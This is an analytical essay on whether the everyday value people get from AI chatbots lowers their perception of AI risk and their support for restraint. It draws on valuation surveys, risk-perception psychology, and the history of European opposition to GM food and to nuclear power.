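Frequency of use predicts a user's valuation better than anything else in the survey. After allowing for other characteristics, the median valuation was about $37 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. It was about $9 higher for people who used AI for work than for those who did not, and about $9 higher for men than for women. Older people valued AI more than younger people did, although younger people are more likely to use it. People who looked things up with AI valued it more than users who did not, so a search engine is evidently not a perfect substitute for everybody.

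Having a paid subscription added only $2.90 to the sum users demanded to give up their chatbot for a month. The small difference makes sense because a subscriber who gives up her chatbot can also stop paying for it, so the sum she demands is her gain after the fee. Valuations did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, or between people who used one tool and people who used several. Users apparently want a chatbot but don't much mind which one, so most would lose little if a single product were withdrawn while its rivals stayed available.

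The median is the more useful of the two figures for a campaign, because it describes the user in the middle and each user has one vote however much she values AI. But a low median doesn't guarantee that the typical user would accept restraint calmly. The survey offered users money, and someone who would happily sell a month of access for $11 may still resent a law that takes it away without compensation. There are also 34 million people with a lot to lose, and they could protest loudly.

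### How far to trust the valuations

The payments in the AI surveys were hypothetical, so no one gave up real money by refusing an offer or a month of AI use by accepting one. In other studies, hypothetical valuations have usually been higher than real ones. When Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers valued Facebook in 2016, they made the offer real for a few people chosen at random, and the median user wanted about $48 to leave it for a month. That is more than four times the AI median of a decade later, even before adjusting for inflation. The AI surveys included no such check, and their write-up lists one as a task for future research.

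Careless answers could also cause error, and they affect the mean more than the median. About half of the people who click at random will refuse $500, and each of them will appear to value AI very highly. This probably isn't a large problem, because nearly everyone passed the survey's attention check. But only about 270 people saw the $500 offer, and 12 percent of them, just over 30 people, refused it, so a few careless clicks would noticeably change an estimate in the billions of dollars.

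Members of Prolific earn money by working online, so they are probably more comfortable with digital tools than the average American. Restricting the sample to people who already use AI reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because Prolific members who use AI may use it more heavily than other AI users do. Prolific members are also used to small payments, so $10 may tempt them more than it would tempt a lawyer. The first bias raises the amount they would accept to give up AI, and the second lowers it.

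The question covered only one month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think people might ask for more than twelve times as much to give up AI for a year, which would make the researchers' annual total too low. A user can put off a difficult spreadsheet for a month but not for a year. However, people adapt, and after a few weeks they might miss AI less than they had feared.

The $172 billion is the gain to users, not the net benefit of AI to society. It leaves out harms to other people, such as workers who lose their jobs or people whom users deceive with AI, and harms that users may not notice in themselves, such as the gradual loss of a skill. A person can demand $500 to give up her chatbot and, without contradicting herself, still want the law to limit what AI companies do.

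### What households did

Browsing records offer evidence that doesn't depend on hypothetical offers. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. To avoid comparing users directly with non-users, the researchers scored each household by the share of its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that went to websites whose functions ChatGPT could later perform. High-scoring households were more likely to adopt ChatGPT, so the researchers compared how browsing changed in high-scoring and low-scoring households and attributed the difference to ChatGPT.

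Blank and colleagues estimate that adopting ChatGPT barely changed the time households spent on productive online tasks, such as education and job searches, but increased their leisure browsing more than fourfold. Most ChatGPT use occurred during productive tasks, so they infer that it made those tasks quicker and that people spent the saved time on leisure. Using a model, they estimate that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient.

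A fourfold increase is hard to believe, and the method could produce one by mistake. A household whose score was one standard deviation higher was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. To estimate the effect on an adopter, the researchers in effect divide the difference in leisure browsing by this difference in adoption, which magnifies it about forty times. A 4 percent difference in browsing with some other cause would be enough to produce the whole result. The pandemic could be one such cause, because many families were doing schoolwork and job searches at home in 2021 and would have done less of both later with or without ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues compare households of similar age and income in the same region and adjust for the kinds of sites they visited, which should remove some of this problem. Their data also exclude phones and everything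 people do offline.

The study is therefore better evidence that ChatGPT saves people some time at home than of how much time it saves. A family that finishes its online errands sooner and watches more videos may never attribute the extra time to ChatGPT.

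## How a perceived benefit lowers the perceived risk

A benefit could weaken support for restraint in two ways. People may recognise a danger and accept it for what they gain, like a miner who takes a hazardous job for the pay. Or they may like a product so much that its dangers look smaller to them. The miner already knows about the danger, and someone who loves the product might not believe a warning about it. In experiments, reading about a technology's benefits lowers people's estimates of its risk by only about half a point on a ten-point scale. A Dutch survey found little sign that people who saw more benefit in AI chatbots also saw less risk.

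### How much risk people accept for a benefit

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to measure how much danger people accept in return for a benefit. He assumed that society finds an acceptable balance by trial and error, so he could infer that balance from old accident records. According to *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* (Cole and Withey, 1981), he wanted a numerical safety target that engineers could use when designing, for example, nuclear power stations.

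Starr concluded that accepted risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit:

accepted risk ∝ benefit³

Starr concluded that if the benefit doubles, people accept eight times the risk. He also concluded that they accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as smoking, as from involuntary ones, such as living with electricity generation. Using a chatbot is voluntary, but nobody can opt out of the risks that arise when companies build more powerful AI. On Starr's figures, the public should therefore tolerate far less risk from frontier AI than from using chatbots.

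He derived the cubic relationship between risk and benefit partly from data on miners, whose accident rates seemed to rise with about the third power of their wages. He then estimated the risks and benefits of several voluntary and involuntary activities and drew one curve for the voluntary activities and another for the involuntary ones. Both curves looked roughly cubic, and they differed by a factor of about 1,000.

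Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed Starr's data and got different results. Only part of a miner's wage pays for danger, since people in safe jobs get paid too. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for ordinary work, risk rose in proportion to the extra pay rather than to the cube of the wage. For voluntary activities, the best-fitting power was 1.8. The involuntary curve rested on four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit. Fitting the other three gave a sixth power. Doubling the benefit would multiply the accepted risk by about 3.5 on the voluntary curve and 64 on the involuntary one. The refitted curves also cross, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk can't be a constant 1,000.

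The benefit estimates were partly guesswork. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per American per year by estimating how much national output would fall without it. Otway and Cohen used the output of the utility companies instead and estimated about $100. If the cubic law were true, this tenfold difference in estimated benefit would imply a thousandfold difference in the risk people accept.

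Even perfect accident records would show only the risks that people ran, not whether they knew about them or had much choice. Otway and Cohen still thought that an activity's perceived benefits and drawbacks are related in some way, and Starr had attached caveats to his own formulas. The unsurprising idea that people put up with more danger when they gain more still stands, but without any exponent that could be applied to AI.

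### Why people see less risk in things they like

Psychologists later asked people directly how risky and how beneficial they thought various things were. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, confirmed earlier survey findings that people who judge something to be high in risk tend to judge it low in benefit, and vice versa. People typically rate vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays high in benefit and low in risk, and rate smoking and food additives the opposite way.

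The pattern is odd because risk and benefit probably go together in the world, if anything. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) points out that society would tend to forbid very dangerous things that had little benefit. The dangerous things that remain in use should therefore mostly be valuable.

Alhakami and Slovic found that the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit depended on people's overall evaluation of a thing. If they liked it, they judged its risks to be low and its benefits high. People derive both judgments from one overall feeling instead of examining each separately, a shortcut that Finucane and colleagues named the affect heuristic ("affect" here means a feeling that something is good or bad).

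A rival explanation is that when people are asked how risky something is, they answer whether it is worth having. Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993) argue for this in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, which reanalyses a survey from the late 1970s in which 175 people rated 90 technologies, products and activities. Items that people found more pleasurable got lower risk ratings, even after allowing for how many deaths people expected them to cause. The association with economic benefits was weaker. Gregory and Mendelsohn conclude that the ratings are "net", with some of the benefit already subtracted. If they are right, a chatbot user who gives AI a low risk rating may be aware of the danger but think the benefits are worth it.

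Pleasure was much more strongly associated with low risk ratings for technologies than for other items. This might suggest that private benefits matter more than public ones, but the survey counted personal productivity as an economic benefit. Saving an hour on a report would therefore belong to the category with the weaker association, and only recreational use of a chatbot would clearly belong to the one with the stronger association.

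### Judging in a hurry

Finucane and colleagues tried to separate feeling from calculation by rushing people. Weighing pros and cons takes longer than having a feeling, so hurried people should rely more on feeling and show a stronger inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. In the study, 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items, including cars, cigarettes, nuclear power plants and mobile phones, for risk and for benefit to Australian society. Twenty-eight students had 5.2 seconds per item, timed by an on-screen clock, and the other 26 had no time limit.

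The table gives the results calculated in three ways. A correlation of −1 means a perfect inverse relation, and 0 means no relation. The first two rows leave out cigarettes and solar power, whose extreme ratings would have exaggerated the pattern.

| Correlation between risk and benefit | With clock | Without clock |
|---|---|---|
| Across items, using the group's average ratings | −0.69 | −0.62 |
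| Across items, for each student separately (mean) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Across students, for each item separately (mean) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The relation was stronger under time pressure in every row, as the affect heuristic predicts, but the evidence is thin. The difference in the middle row was only borderline statistically significant, and the time pressure was mild, since students under it took about 4.4 seconds per item and the others about 5.5. For mobile phones, the item most like a chatbot, the relation was slightly weaker under time pressure.

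The table also shows how misleading a correlation across technologies can be. Nearly everyone may agree that vaccines are safer and more useful than cigarettes, which produces a strong correlation across technologies. But that correlation does not show whether the people who think most highly of vaccines are also the least worried about them. A campaigner needs to know whether people who see more benefit in AI than their neighbours do also see less risk in it. The bottom row measures this kind of correlation between people, and it was close to zero among students who had time to think.

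Voters have months to think about a political campaign, but many give it only hurried attention. Finucane and colleagues note that Alhakami and Slovic found stronger correlations for many items without setting a time limit. Participants in that earlier study may have been rushing anyway, because the ratings were part of a longer session.

### Four routes from information to judgment

Correlations leave open whether a benefit changes the risk that people perceive, so Finucane and colleagues ran a second experiment with 219 students at the University of Oregon. (One passage of the paper gives 213, but the four groups add up to 219.) The students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives for risk and benefit on ten-point scales, read a paragraph about each, and rated them again. Every paragraph dealt with either risk or benefit and left the other out. For nuclear power, the theory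 predicts four effects:

- **High benefit:** students read that nuclear power reduces dependence on imported oil and can supply almost unlimited electricity. They feel better about it and judge it less risky.
- **Low benefit:** students read that it supplies only a small share of electricity, which solar power, wind and energy saving could replace. They feel worse about it and judge it riskier.
- **High risk:** students read that the plants can fail unpredictably and leave waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years. They feel worse about it and judge it less beneficial.
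- **Low risk:** students read that the government monitors the industry closely and that its accident rate is similar to that of other power producers. They feel better about it and judge it more beneficial.

Saving on imported oil does not make a reactor less likely to melt down, so someone who considered risk and benefit separately should have changed only the rating that the paragraph was about.

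Many students changed both their risk and benefit ratings. After they read that nuclear power was low in risk, their average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61 and their average benefit rating rose from 5.25 to 6.02. There were twelve such comparisons, covering four kinds of paragraph for each of three technologies. In ten of them, the average rating for the quality the paragraph didn't mention moved as predicted. The two exceptions were the paragraphs that described nuclear power and food preservatives as low in benefit.

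Individuals varied a lot around these averages. The paragraphs moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45 percent of cases, stayed the same in 31 percent and moved in the opposite direction in 23 percent. Both ratings therefore moved as predicted in fewer than a quarter of all cases.

### The replication

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the Oregon experiment with the same paragraphs and a far larger sample. They published their plans in advance and analysed answers from 776 people in the United States and 776 in Britain. Three of the four predictions held. The table gives the average change across the three technologies, in points on the ten-point scale.

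| Paragraph | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Lower perceived risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Higher perceived risk | −0.14 |
| High risk | Lower perceived benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Higher perceived benefit | +0.74 |

People who read that a technology had little benefit believed it, but they did not come to think the technology was more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues suggest that risks may arouse stronger feelings than missing benefits do. People may also sense that useless things are seldom very dangerous. Campaigners who dismiss chatbots as overhyped are therefore unlikely to make people more afraid of AI, although a lack of benefit can reduce support for a product in other ways, as it did for genetically modified crops.

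The drop of 0.62 may overstate how much a benefit lowers perceived risk. Every group read something relevant, and people may change their answers slightly just because they are answering a second time. Comparing the two benefit groups removes that problem. Relative to their first answers, people who read about a high benefit rated the risk 0.48 points lower than people who read about a low one. By the same comparison, reading about a high risk rather than a low one lowered perceived benefit by 1.75 points. Warnings therefore reduced perceived benefit more than praise reduced perceived risk. This is encouraging for campaigners, though the third premise depends on the smaller effect.

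Neither team measured how people felt about the technologies, so it remains unproven that feelings link judgments of benefit and risk. A reader who learns that the country depends heavily on nuclear power might instead reason that regulators would not have allowed this if it were dangerous. Efendic and colleagues did ask the American participants about their mood, and the inverse relation was slightly stronger among those in a more pleasant mood. This only weakly supports a role for feelings, because mood is not the same as a feeling about nuclear power.

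### A chatbot user hears a warning

Suppose a woman practises for a job interview with a chatbot and gets the job. She then hears a researcher on the radio warn that future AI systems could escape human control. She has no way to check this, so she relies on her general feeling about AI, which is favourable, and decides the researcher is exaggerating. Her good experience has lowered the risk she perceives, as the high-benefit paragraph did for its readers.

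Equally, if the warning frightens her, she may start to find the chatbot less impressive, as readers of the high-risk paragraphs did with nuclear power. An announcement that independent inspectors had found the newest models safe might raise her opinion of the chatbot. If the chatbot gave her bad advice, she would probably think it less useful, but the replication gives no reason to expect that she would also think AI more dangerous.

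Her case differs from the experiments in two ways. She has months of personal experience, which could have a much stronger effect than reading one paragraph. But the participants rated the risk and benefit of the same thing, whereas her benefit comes from a product on her phone and the warning is about systems nobody has built yet. If she thinks of these as unrelated, her fondness for the product may not make the future systems seem any safer.

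People's overall feeling about AI can also come from things other than its usefulness. A user might resent an AI company for training its chatbot on artists' work without permission, or dislike its chief executive, and so judge AI dangerous while using it every day. Gregory and Mendelsohn speculated that people may be wary of technologies controlled by third parties such as corporations. The theory predicts that feelings about a company would affect perceived risk, but none of these experiments varied those feelings.

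### Risk and benefit in a survey on AI

Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for health*, measured the perceived benefits and risks of AI in the same people. In September 2025 they surveyed 1,388 Dutch adults from a panel drawn at random from the population register. Of these adults, 57 percent had used a chatbot. Participants imagined asking a chatbot about a health problem, such as anaemia or an eating disorder. They then rated their agreement with statements about benefits, such as being able to ask unlimited questions, and about risks, such as leaks of private information.

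On five-point scales, people rated the benefits at 3.65 on average and the risks at 3.54, both above the midpoint. Those who had heard of chatbots but never used them rated the benefits about 0.4 standard deviations lower than users did. Beets and colleagues report no significant difference in perceived risk between users and non-users. More educated people and left-wing voters perceived higher risk.

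A rough estimate from the published figures also puts the correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit close to zero, whereas the affect heuristic predicts a clearly negative one. Beets and colleagues first used perceived risk alone to predict whether people intended to use a chatbot, and then used risk and benefit together. If people who saw more risk had also seen much less benefit, the risk coefficient in the first model would have included some of the effect of low benefit, and it would have moved closer to zero once benefit was added. Instead, it went from −0.14 to −0.16.

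The format of the questions may have hidden a negative correlation. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read and would have scored high on both scales. The statements also listed particular risks and benefits, which may have encouraged people to think about each one instead of relying on a general feeling. The survey was about health questions, so people might answer differently about AI that escapes human control.

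Perceived benefit predicted the intention to use a chatbot about three times as strongly as perceived risk did. Beets and colleagues suggest that this is because some risks don't affect users directly, or because users haven't experienced them yet. These respondents are more like the miner, who knows the work is dangerous and does it anyway, than the enthusiast who can't see the danger. But people who intend to use a chatbot may still support restraint, and Cole and Withey cautioned in 1981 that nobody knew how much perceived risk affects people's decisions to oppose a technology.

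## Genetically modified crops and the benefits consumers did not see

People's opposition to a technology may depend less on how dangerous they think it is than on whether they see any point in it. *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) concluded this about genetically modified (GM) food, which met fierce opposition in Europe in the late 1990s. This would explain why Europeans accepted medicines made with the same technique. But a lack of benefits can't be the whole explanation, because American shoppers gained no more from the same crops and mostly did not object.

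### Who gained from the first crops

Scientists make a GM crop by inserting a gene, often from another species, into a plant's DNA. American farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996, and two traits dominated. Herbicide-tolerant soya survives a weedkiller that kills the weeds around it, so a farmer can spray the whole field. Insect-resistant maize makes a protein that kills certain caterpillars, so the farmer needs less insecticide. Seed companies such as Monsanto charged extra for the seed, and Monsanto also sold the weedkiller.

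GM crops made almost no difference that shoppers could notice. Much of the harvest became animal feed, and much of the rest became ingredients such as soya oil and maize syrup. A biscuit made with GM soya looked and tasted the same. Even if the soya was cheaper, it made up too little of the biscuit's cost to change the price much.

### The European campaign

In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE ("mad cow disease"), after years of saying that beef was safe. Later that year the first American GM soya reached Europe, already mixed with ordinary soya. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. The cloning was unrelated to GM soya, but it led to newspaper stories about designer babies.

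Environmental groups had criticised genetic engineering since the 1980s without attracting much attention. Now their activists blocked ships and tore up field trials, and Friends of the Earth leafleted supermarket customers. In March 1998 the British chain Iceland, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, said it would remove GM ingredients from its own products. Its larger rivals followed within about a year. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, attributes their decision more to competition than to safety. The withdrawals still alarmed people in his British discussion groups, who concluded from them that they had been eating unsafe food for years.

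Several governments banned crops that the European Union (EU) had approved. In June 1999 five of them said they would block new approvals, which created a de facto moratorium. It lasted until May 2004, when the EU approved a GM sweetcorn under stricter labelling rules. The effects were still visible in 2018, when European farmers grew about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops and American farmers grew more than 70 million.

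European shoppers gave up very little for this. Supermarkets could buy ordinary soya instead, and the biscuits stayed the same.

### People who saw no benefit

Gaskell and colleagues held group discussions in ten European countries. Participants seldom used the word "risk" and instead asked why anyone would modify food when the shops were already full of it. After these discussions, the researchers began to doubt companies' and regulators' assumption that the public exaggerated the risks of GM food and that accurate information would calm people.

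To test the idea, the researchers used a 1999 Eurobarometer, one of the EU's regular opinion surveys, with about 1,000 respondents in each of 17 countries. They grouped people by whether they agreed that GM food "will bring benefits to many people" and that it "poses no risk to future generations", then looked at how many in each group thought GM food should be encouraged.

| Group | Sees benefit | Sees risk | Share of respondents | Would encourage GM food |
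|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | Yes | Yes | 18% | 52% |
| Relaxed | Yes | No | 14% | 81% |
| Sceptical | No | Yes | 62% | 17% |
| Uninterested | No | No | 6% | 27% |

About half of the people who saw both a benefit and a risk in GM food still supported it. Most people who saw neither did not support it, so seeing no risk was not enough to win them over. That group was small, however, and may have had no real opinion.

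The 62 percent is based only on the 4,524 people who took a definite position on both statements. The survey asked about half of its respondents the detailed questions on GM food, and the sceptics were probably about a third of that half.

Gaskell and colleagues suggest that many sceptics used a lexicographic heuristic, meaning that they considered one criterion at a time and weighed the risks of GM food only if they first saw a benefit. A shopper who thinks this way might first ask whether GM tomatoes are any better or cheaper than her usual ones. If they aren't, she leaves them on the shelf without considering whether they are safe, so telling her that the risk is tiny would not change her decision.

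If this is right, perceived risk should reduce support less among people who see no benefit, and it did. Among people who strongly agreed that GM food was beneficial, those who saw the most risk scored about 0.7 points lower on support than those who saw the least. Among people who saw no benefit, the gap was only about 0.3 points. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for gender, education, knowledge of biology, optimism about technology, and trust in the food industry and government.

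The effect was small, though. Letting the influence of perceived risk depend on perceived benefit raised the variation in support that the model explained from 27.0 to 27.3 percent. The effect could also come from how the survey measured support. Most people who saw no benefit were already opposed, so their answers had little room to become more negative however much risk they saw. Gaskell and colleagues themselves offer a simpler explanation, that everyone considers both risk and benefit but some people weigh them differently.

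The sceptics may also have been frightened first and denied the benefits afterwards. The affect heuristic predicts this, and warnings did lower perceived benefit in the experiments on nuclear power and food preservatives. Gaskell and colleagues respond with the example of mobile phones. Newspapers often reported fears that phones caused brain damage, especially in children, yet more people bought them every year because they were useful. The researchers admit that the comparison is not quite fair, because people can choose not to use a mobile phone but could eat GM soya without knowing it.

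### Food and medicine

The same survey covered other uses of biotechnology. Gaskell calls people "opponents" of a use if they thought it useless, risky, immoral and not worth encouraging. "Risk-tolerant supporters" also saw a risk but thought the use beneficial, moral and worth encouraging.

| Use | Opponents, 1996 | Opponents, 1999 | Risk-tolerant supporters, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM food | 39% | 53% | 25% |
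| GM crops | 21% | 34% | 33% |
| Medicines from GM bacteria | 9% | 13% | 47% |

The percentages exclude people whose answers fitted none of Gaskell's three common patterns (the third was support without any perceived risk). Those excluded made up about half the sample, so opponents of GM food were only 24 percent of all respondents in 1999.

The survey's example of a GM medicine was insulin for diabetics, which bacteria produce after scientists give them a human gene. That sounds at least as unnatural as a soya bean that survives weedkiller, yet nearly half the people in the table supported such medicines despite seeing a risk in them. Opposition to them rose by only four points between 1996 and 1999, compared with 14 points for food. An obvious benefit may have protected medicines from the alarm of those years. It also helped that BSE was a food scare and that campaigners were targeting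 supermarkets rather than pharmacies.

People surveyed were more opposed to GM food than to GM crops, even though the interviewers' description of the food offered more to consumers. Interviewers said genetic modification could add protein to food, keep it fresh for longer or change its taste, all of which might appeal to a shopper. They described GM crops as resistant to insects, which mainly helps the farmer. This complicates the idea that GM food failed because only farmers gained from it. Gaskell attributes the stronger opposition to GM food to BSE, which had made Europeans nervous about what they ate, and to the lack of labels, which left them unable to avoid GM ingredients.

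### When shoppers were offered something

One GM product did offer European shoppers a visible benefit, a lower price. From February 1996, the British supermarket chains Sainsbury's and Safeway sold a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes for less per gram than ordinary purée. Customers bought more than 1.8 million cans. Sales fell as the controversy grew in 1998, and the chains soon withdrew the product. The lower price was evidently enough for many people before the campaign against GM food reached its height, but it did not keep the purée on sale afterwards.

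Experiments with other products were less encouraging for the industry. In *Consumer acceptance of genetically modified food products in Europe*, Grunert describes research in which people in Denmark, Germany, Britain and Italy considered a GM yoghurt. They recognised that it was low in fat and free of additives, but thought it unwholesome and did not trust it. Grunert concludes that such negative associations outweighed the benefits, and that fear of the technology stopped people from appreciating them. If so, adding a benefit would not have been enough to make consumers accept the product.

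Grunert also reports a test with beer brewed using GM yeast. People chose between this beer, labelled as GM, and three conventional brands, so random choice would have given it 25 percent. About 20 percent of those who saw only the label preferred it. Other participants first received a balanced brochure, a product information sheet or one of two advertisements, which promised a 70 percent saving in energy. Only 13 to 15 percent of them preferred the GM beer. Grunert interprets this as a sign that any information, even praise, reminded people of their existing objections.

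But the beer was a poor test of private benefit, because saving energy in a brewery mainly helps the environment and only one advertisement mentioned saving the drinker money. The result fits Grunert's own observation that the benefits of GM food often seemed marginal, abstract or limited to the producer.

More recent research on gene editing, which changes a plant's or animal's DNA without necessarily adding genes from another species, suggests the opposite. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *When gene editing offers health and nutritional benefits, consumer acceptance rises significantly* (2025), people said they were more likely to buy edited pork, eggs, tomatoes and bananas after learning what the editing was for. The research came from a food industry foundation and measured intentions rather than purchases, so the tomato purée is probably better evidence.

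### Why Americans did not object

Americans were eating the same GM soya and maize, which had no visible benefits for them either. Yet 69 percent of Americans agreed that GM food was useful when asked the 1999 survey questions, compared with 46 percent of Europeans. Gaskell and colleagues think this gap in perceived usefulness may be one of the more important reasons public opinion differed. Since the products were the same, something else must have made Americans more likely to see a benefit.

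Trust may help explain why Americans and Europeans viewed GM technology differently. For *Categories of GM risk-benefit perceptions and their antecedents* (2004), Traill, Jaeger and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, France and Britain in 2002. People who trusted the government and the food industry tended to think GM technology less risky, while those who trusted activists tended to think it riskier. Americans were more likely to trust government and industry, and Europeans to trust activists. A favourable attitude to technology in general mattered more than any other attitude in the study, and it was also more common among Americans. After allowing for such differences, the researchers found that where people lived had only a limited influence.

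Timing also helped GM crops avoid protest in the United States. Gaskell points out that American regulators had settled their rules and farmers had planted millions of acres before the controversy began, whereas European governments were still arguing over their rules when the imports arrived. Many Americans also didn't know they were eating GM food, because federal law did not require companies to disclose it until 2022. Their lack of protest is therefore weak evidence that they had considered the technology and accepted it.

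Comparisons within Europe are also evidence against explaining opposition to GM food by a lack of consumer benefits alone. In 1999, by Gaskell's measure, 81 percent of Greeks with one of the common patterns of opinion opposed GM food, compared with 25 percent of the Dutch. Greek shoppers had no less to gain than Dutch ones, but Greece had seen an intensive national campaign. The lack of benefits was also constant, so it cannot explain why European opposition rose so quickly after 1996.

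BSE can't fully explain the rise either. The British announcement came several months before the 1996 survey, so the answers should already have reflected the immediate shock. The announcement may later have made people less willing to believe official reassurances about GM food. Gaskell adds that many governments both promoted and regulated biotechnology, which made people doubt that regulators were impartial.

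Most plausibly, these explanations work together. The food scares, the campaign and distrust of regulators gave Europeans reasons to object, and without a benefit they had no reason to overlook their doubts. This supports a modest version of the third premise, that private benefits lower support for restraint. People may tolerate a risk for a large and obvious benefit, such as insulin for a diabetic, but a slightly cheaper tomato purée may not be enough to keep them buying it after a food scare.

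### The EU's new rules

The EU is now relaxing its rules for some newer techniques, although its citizens are still wary. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that gene-edited plants came under the 2001 law on genetically modified organisms. On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation that will exempt many of these plants. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028.

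The regulation covers plants whose DNA breeders have altered without adding genes from outside the natural breeding pool. The European Commission's *New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* describes two categories. Category 1 plants have changes that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, and the law will treat them like conventional plants once officials have verified this. Category 2 plants have more complex changes and will still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a GMO label. Organic farmers may not use either kind.

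Crops with genes from unrelated species stay under the old law, so the EU has not reversed the restrictions that campaigners won in the 1990s. Category 1 also excludes plants that tolerate herbicides or make their own insecticide, the two traits that began the controversy. The campaign group GMWatch acknowledges in *Review 606* that the industry has won deregulation of newer techniques in Britain and the EU, but could not undo the restrictions on older GM crops. England had already relaxed its rules, and HGF Law's *Precision-Bred Plants* (2026) reports that Great Britain will adopt the EU system in July 2028.

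Shoppers do not seem to have demanded the change. Eko's *Poll* reports that 82 percent of 1,022 Danes polled in October 2025 opposed loosening the rules. Eko campaigns against deregulation, and the question began with a reminder that existing law was strict and required labels, which probably raised the figure.

Cyprus Mail's *Europeans remain wary of innovative foods despite recognising benefits* (2026) reports on a broader and more informative EU survey. In it, 68 percent of respondents thought food innovation could help farmers and producers cope with problems such as drought and pests, but 51 percent viewed innovative foods negatively and 39 percent positively. Half would feel comfortable eating fruit and vegetables from crops adapted to drought, pests or extreme weather, the highest figure for any product in the survey. Recognising that farmers benefit is evidently not enough to make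 people like the food, much as Gaskell and colleagues would predict.

Supporters of the new rules emphasise resilience to climate change and the competitiveness of European agriculture, which mostly benefit farmers, companies or society as a whole. Some of the crops could help consumers directly, such as the low-gluten wheat that The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) mentions alongside disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize.

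Category 1 seed will carry a label, but food made from it does not have to. Safe Food Advocacy Europe, a consumer group quoted in AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026), objects that these plants will be "invisible and undetectable". Without food labels, supermarket sales won't show whether shoppers have come to accept the technology or don't know they are buying food made with it.

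## Nuclear power as a product with replaceable benefits

Nuclear power stations supply electricity, which almost everyone uses and would hate to lose. Campaigners nevertheless kept Austria's only nuclear plant from opening and helped to close every reactor in Germany. They succeeded partly because they asked people to give up one way of making electricity rather than electricity itself. But accidents strongly influenced when governments acted, and some reactors were too expensive.

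### A benefit people could get elsewhere

Power stations feed a shared network, and electricity from a reactor works the same in the home as electricity from a dam or a coal plant. Households therefore notice a reactor's closure only if it causes blackouts or raises their bills, and the rise may be small. Suppose a plant supplies 11 percent of a country's electricity and the replacement costs 50 percent more to generate. Total generating costs rise by 5.5 percent (0.11 × 0.5), and household bills rise by less because they also cover wires and taxes.

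People near a nuclear plant have more at stake, because an accident would threaten their homes and farms, while most of the electricity goes to people who live elsewhere. In 1975, as Bayer recounts in *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, more than 28,000 demonstrators occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, in the wine-growing south-west of West Germany. The state's premier, Hans Filbinger, warned that without the reactor the first lights would go out by the end of the decade. The power company never built it, and the blackouts he predicted did not happen.

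### Austria: a finished plant that never opened

On 5 November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to start up Zwentendorf, a completed 730-megawatt plant on the Danube, about 35 kilometres from Vienna. A television advertisement for its operator, quoted in hdgö's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, promised "efficiency and independence". In a newspaper letter reprinted in Zentrum polis' *1968 bis 1978*, Chancellor Bruno Kreisky asked whether the country should have waited to build the plant until it was choking on a power shortage, and whether it made sense to let an investment of 8 billion schillings rot. PLAGE, an Austrian anti-nuclear group, remembers the wasted money as the strongest argument for voting Yes.

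The No side won by 50.5 to 49.5 percent, a margin of about 30,000 votes. That same month, Musil (1978), in *Die Stromversorgung nach der Volksabstimmung*, assessed the effect on the electricity supply. Zwentendorf would have generated 4,200 gigawatt-hours a year, or 11.1 percent of Austria's electricity. Musil still expected no shortage unless a long cold spell coincided with very low hydroelectric output and the failure of a large thermal power station. Demand had grown more slowly than planners expected, and the power companies could run their other plants harder, import more and export less. Austria's net exports in 1977 had been 3,965 gigawatt-hours, almost as much as Zwentendorf would have produced. Musil did expect higher costs and greater dependence on imported energy.

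In 1986 a coal plant opened at nearby Dürnrohr, where it could use infrastructure intended for Zwentendorf. According to Austria-Forum's *Dürnrohr*, its two units had a combined capacity of 757 megawatts, slightly more than the nuclear plant's. EVN (2025), which owned one of the units, calls Dürnrohr the replacement site for Zwentendorf. Burning coal pollutes the air and warms the climate, but customers could not tell that their electricity came from a different source.

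The vote was an imperfect measure of whether Austrians valued nuclear electricity. Polls had predicted a comfortable win for Yes. Shortly before the vote, Kreisky hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote No. The conservative People's Party had also dropped its support for opening the plant. Bayer thinks this was decisive because many of the party's pro-nuclear supporters did not vote.

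Bayer also reports that support rose with distance from nuclear sites, including foreign ones. Distance from Zwentendorf had no such effect. Vienna voted 55.4 percent in favour, while Vorarlberg, at the other end of the country, voted 84.4 percent against. People in Vorarlberg had already fought a Swiss reactor planned for Rüthi, a few kilometres from the Austrian town of Feldkirch. The reactor would have exposed them to the risk of an accident while serving Swiss customers. Their main regional newspaper had also opposed nuclear power throughout the 1970s.

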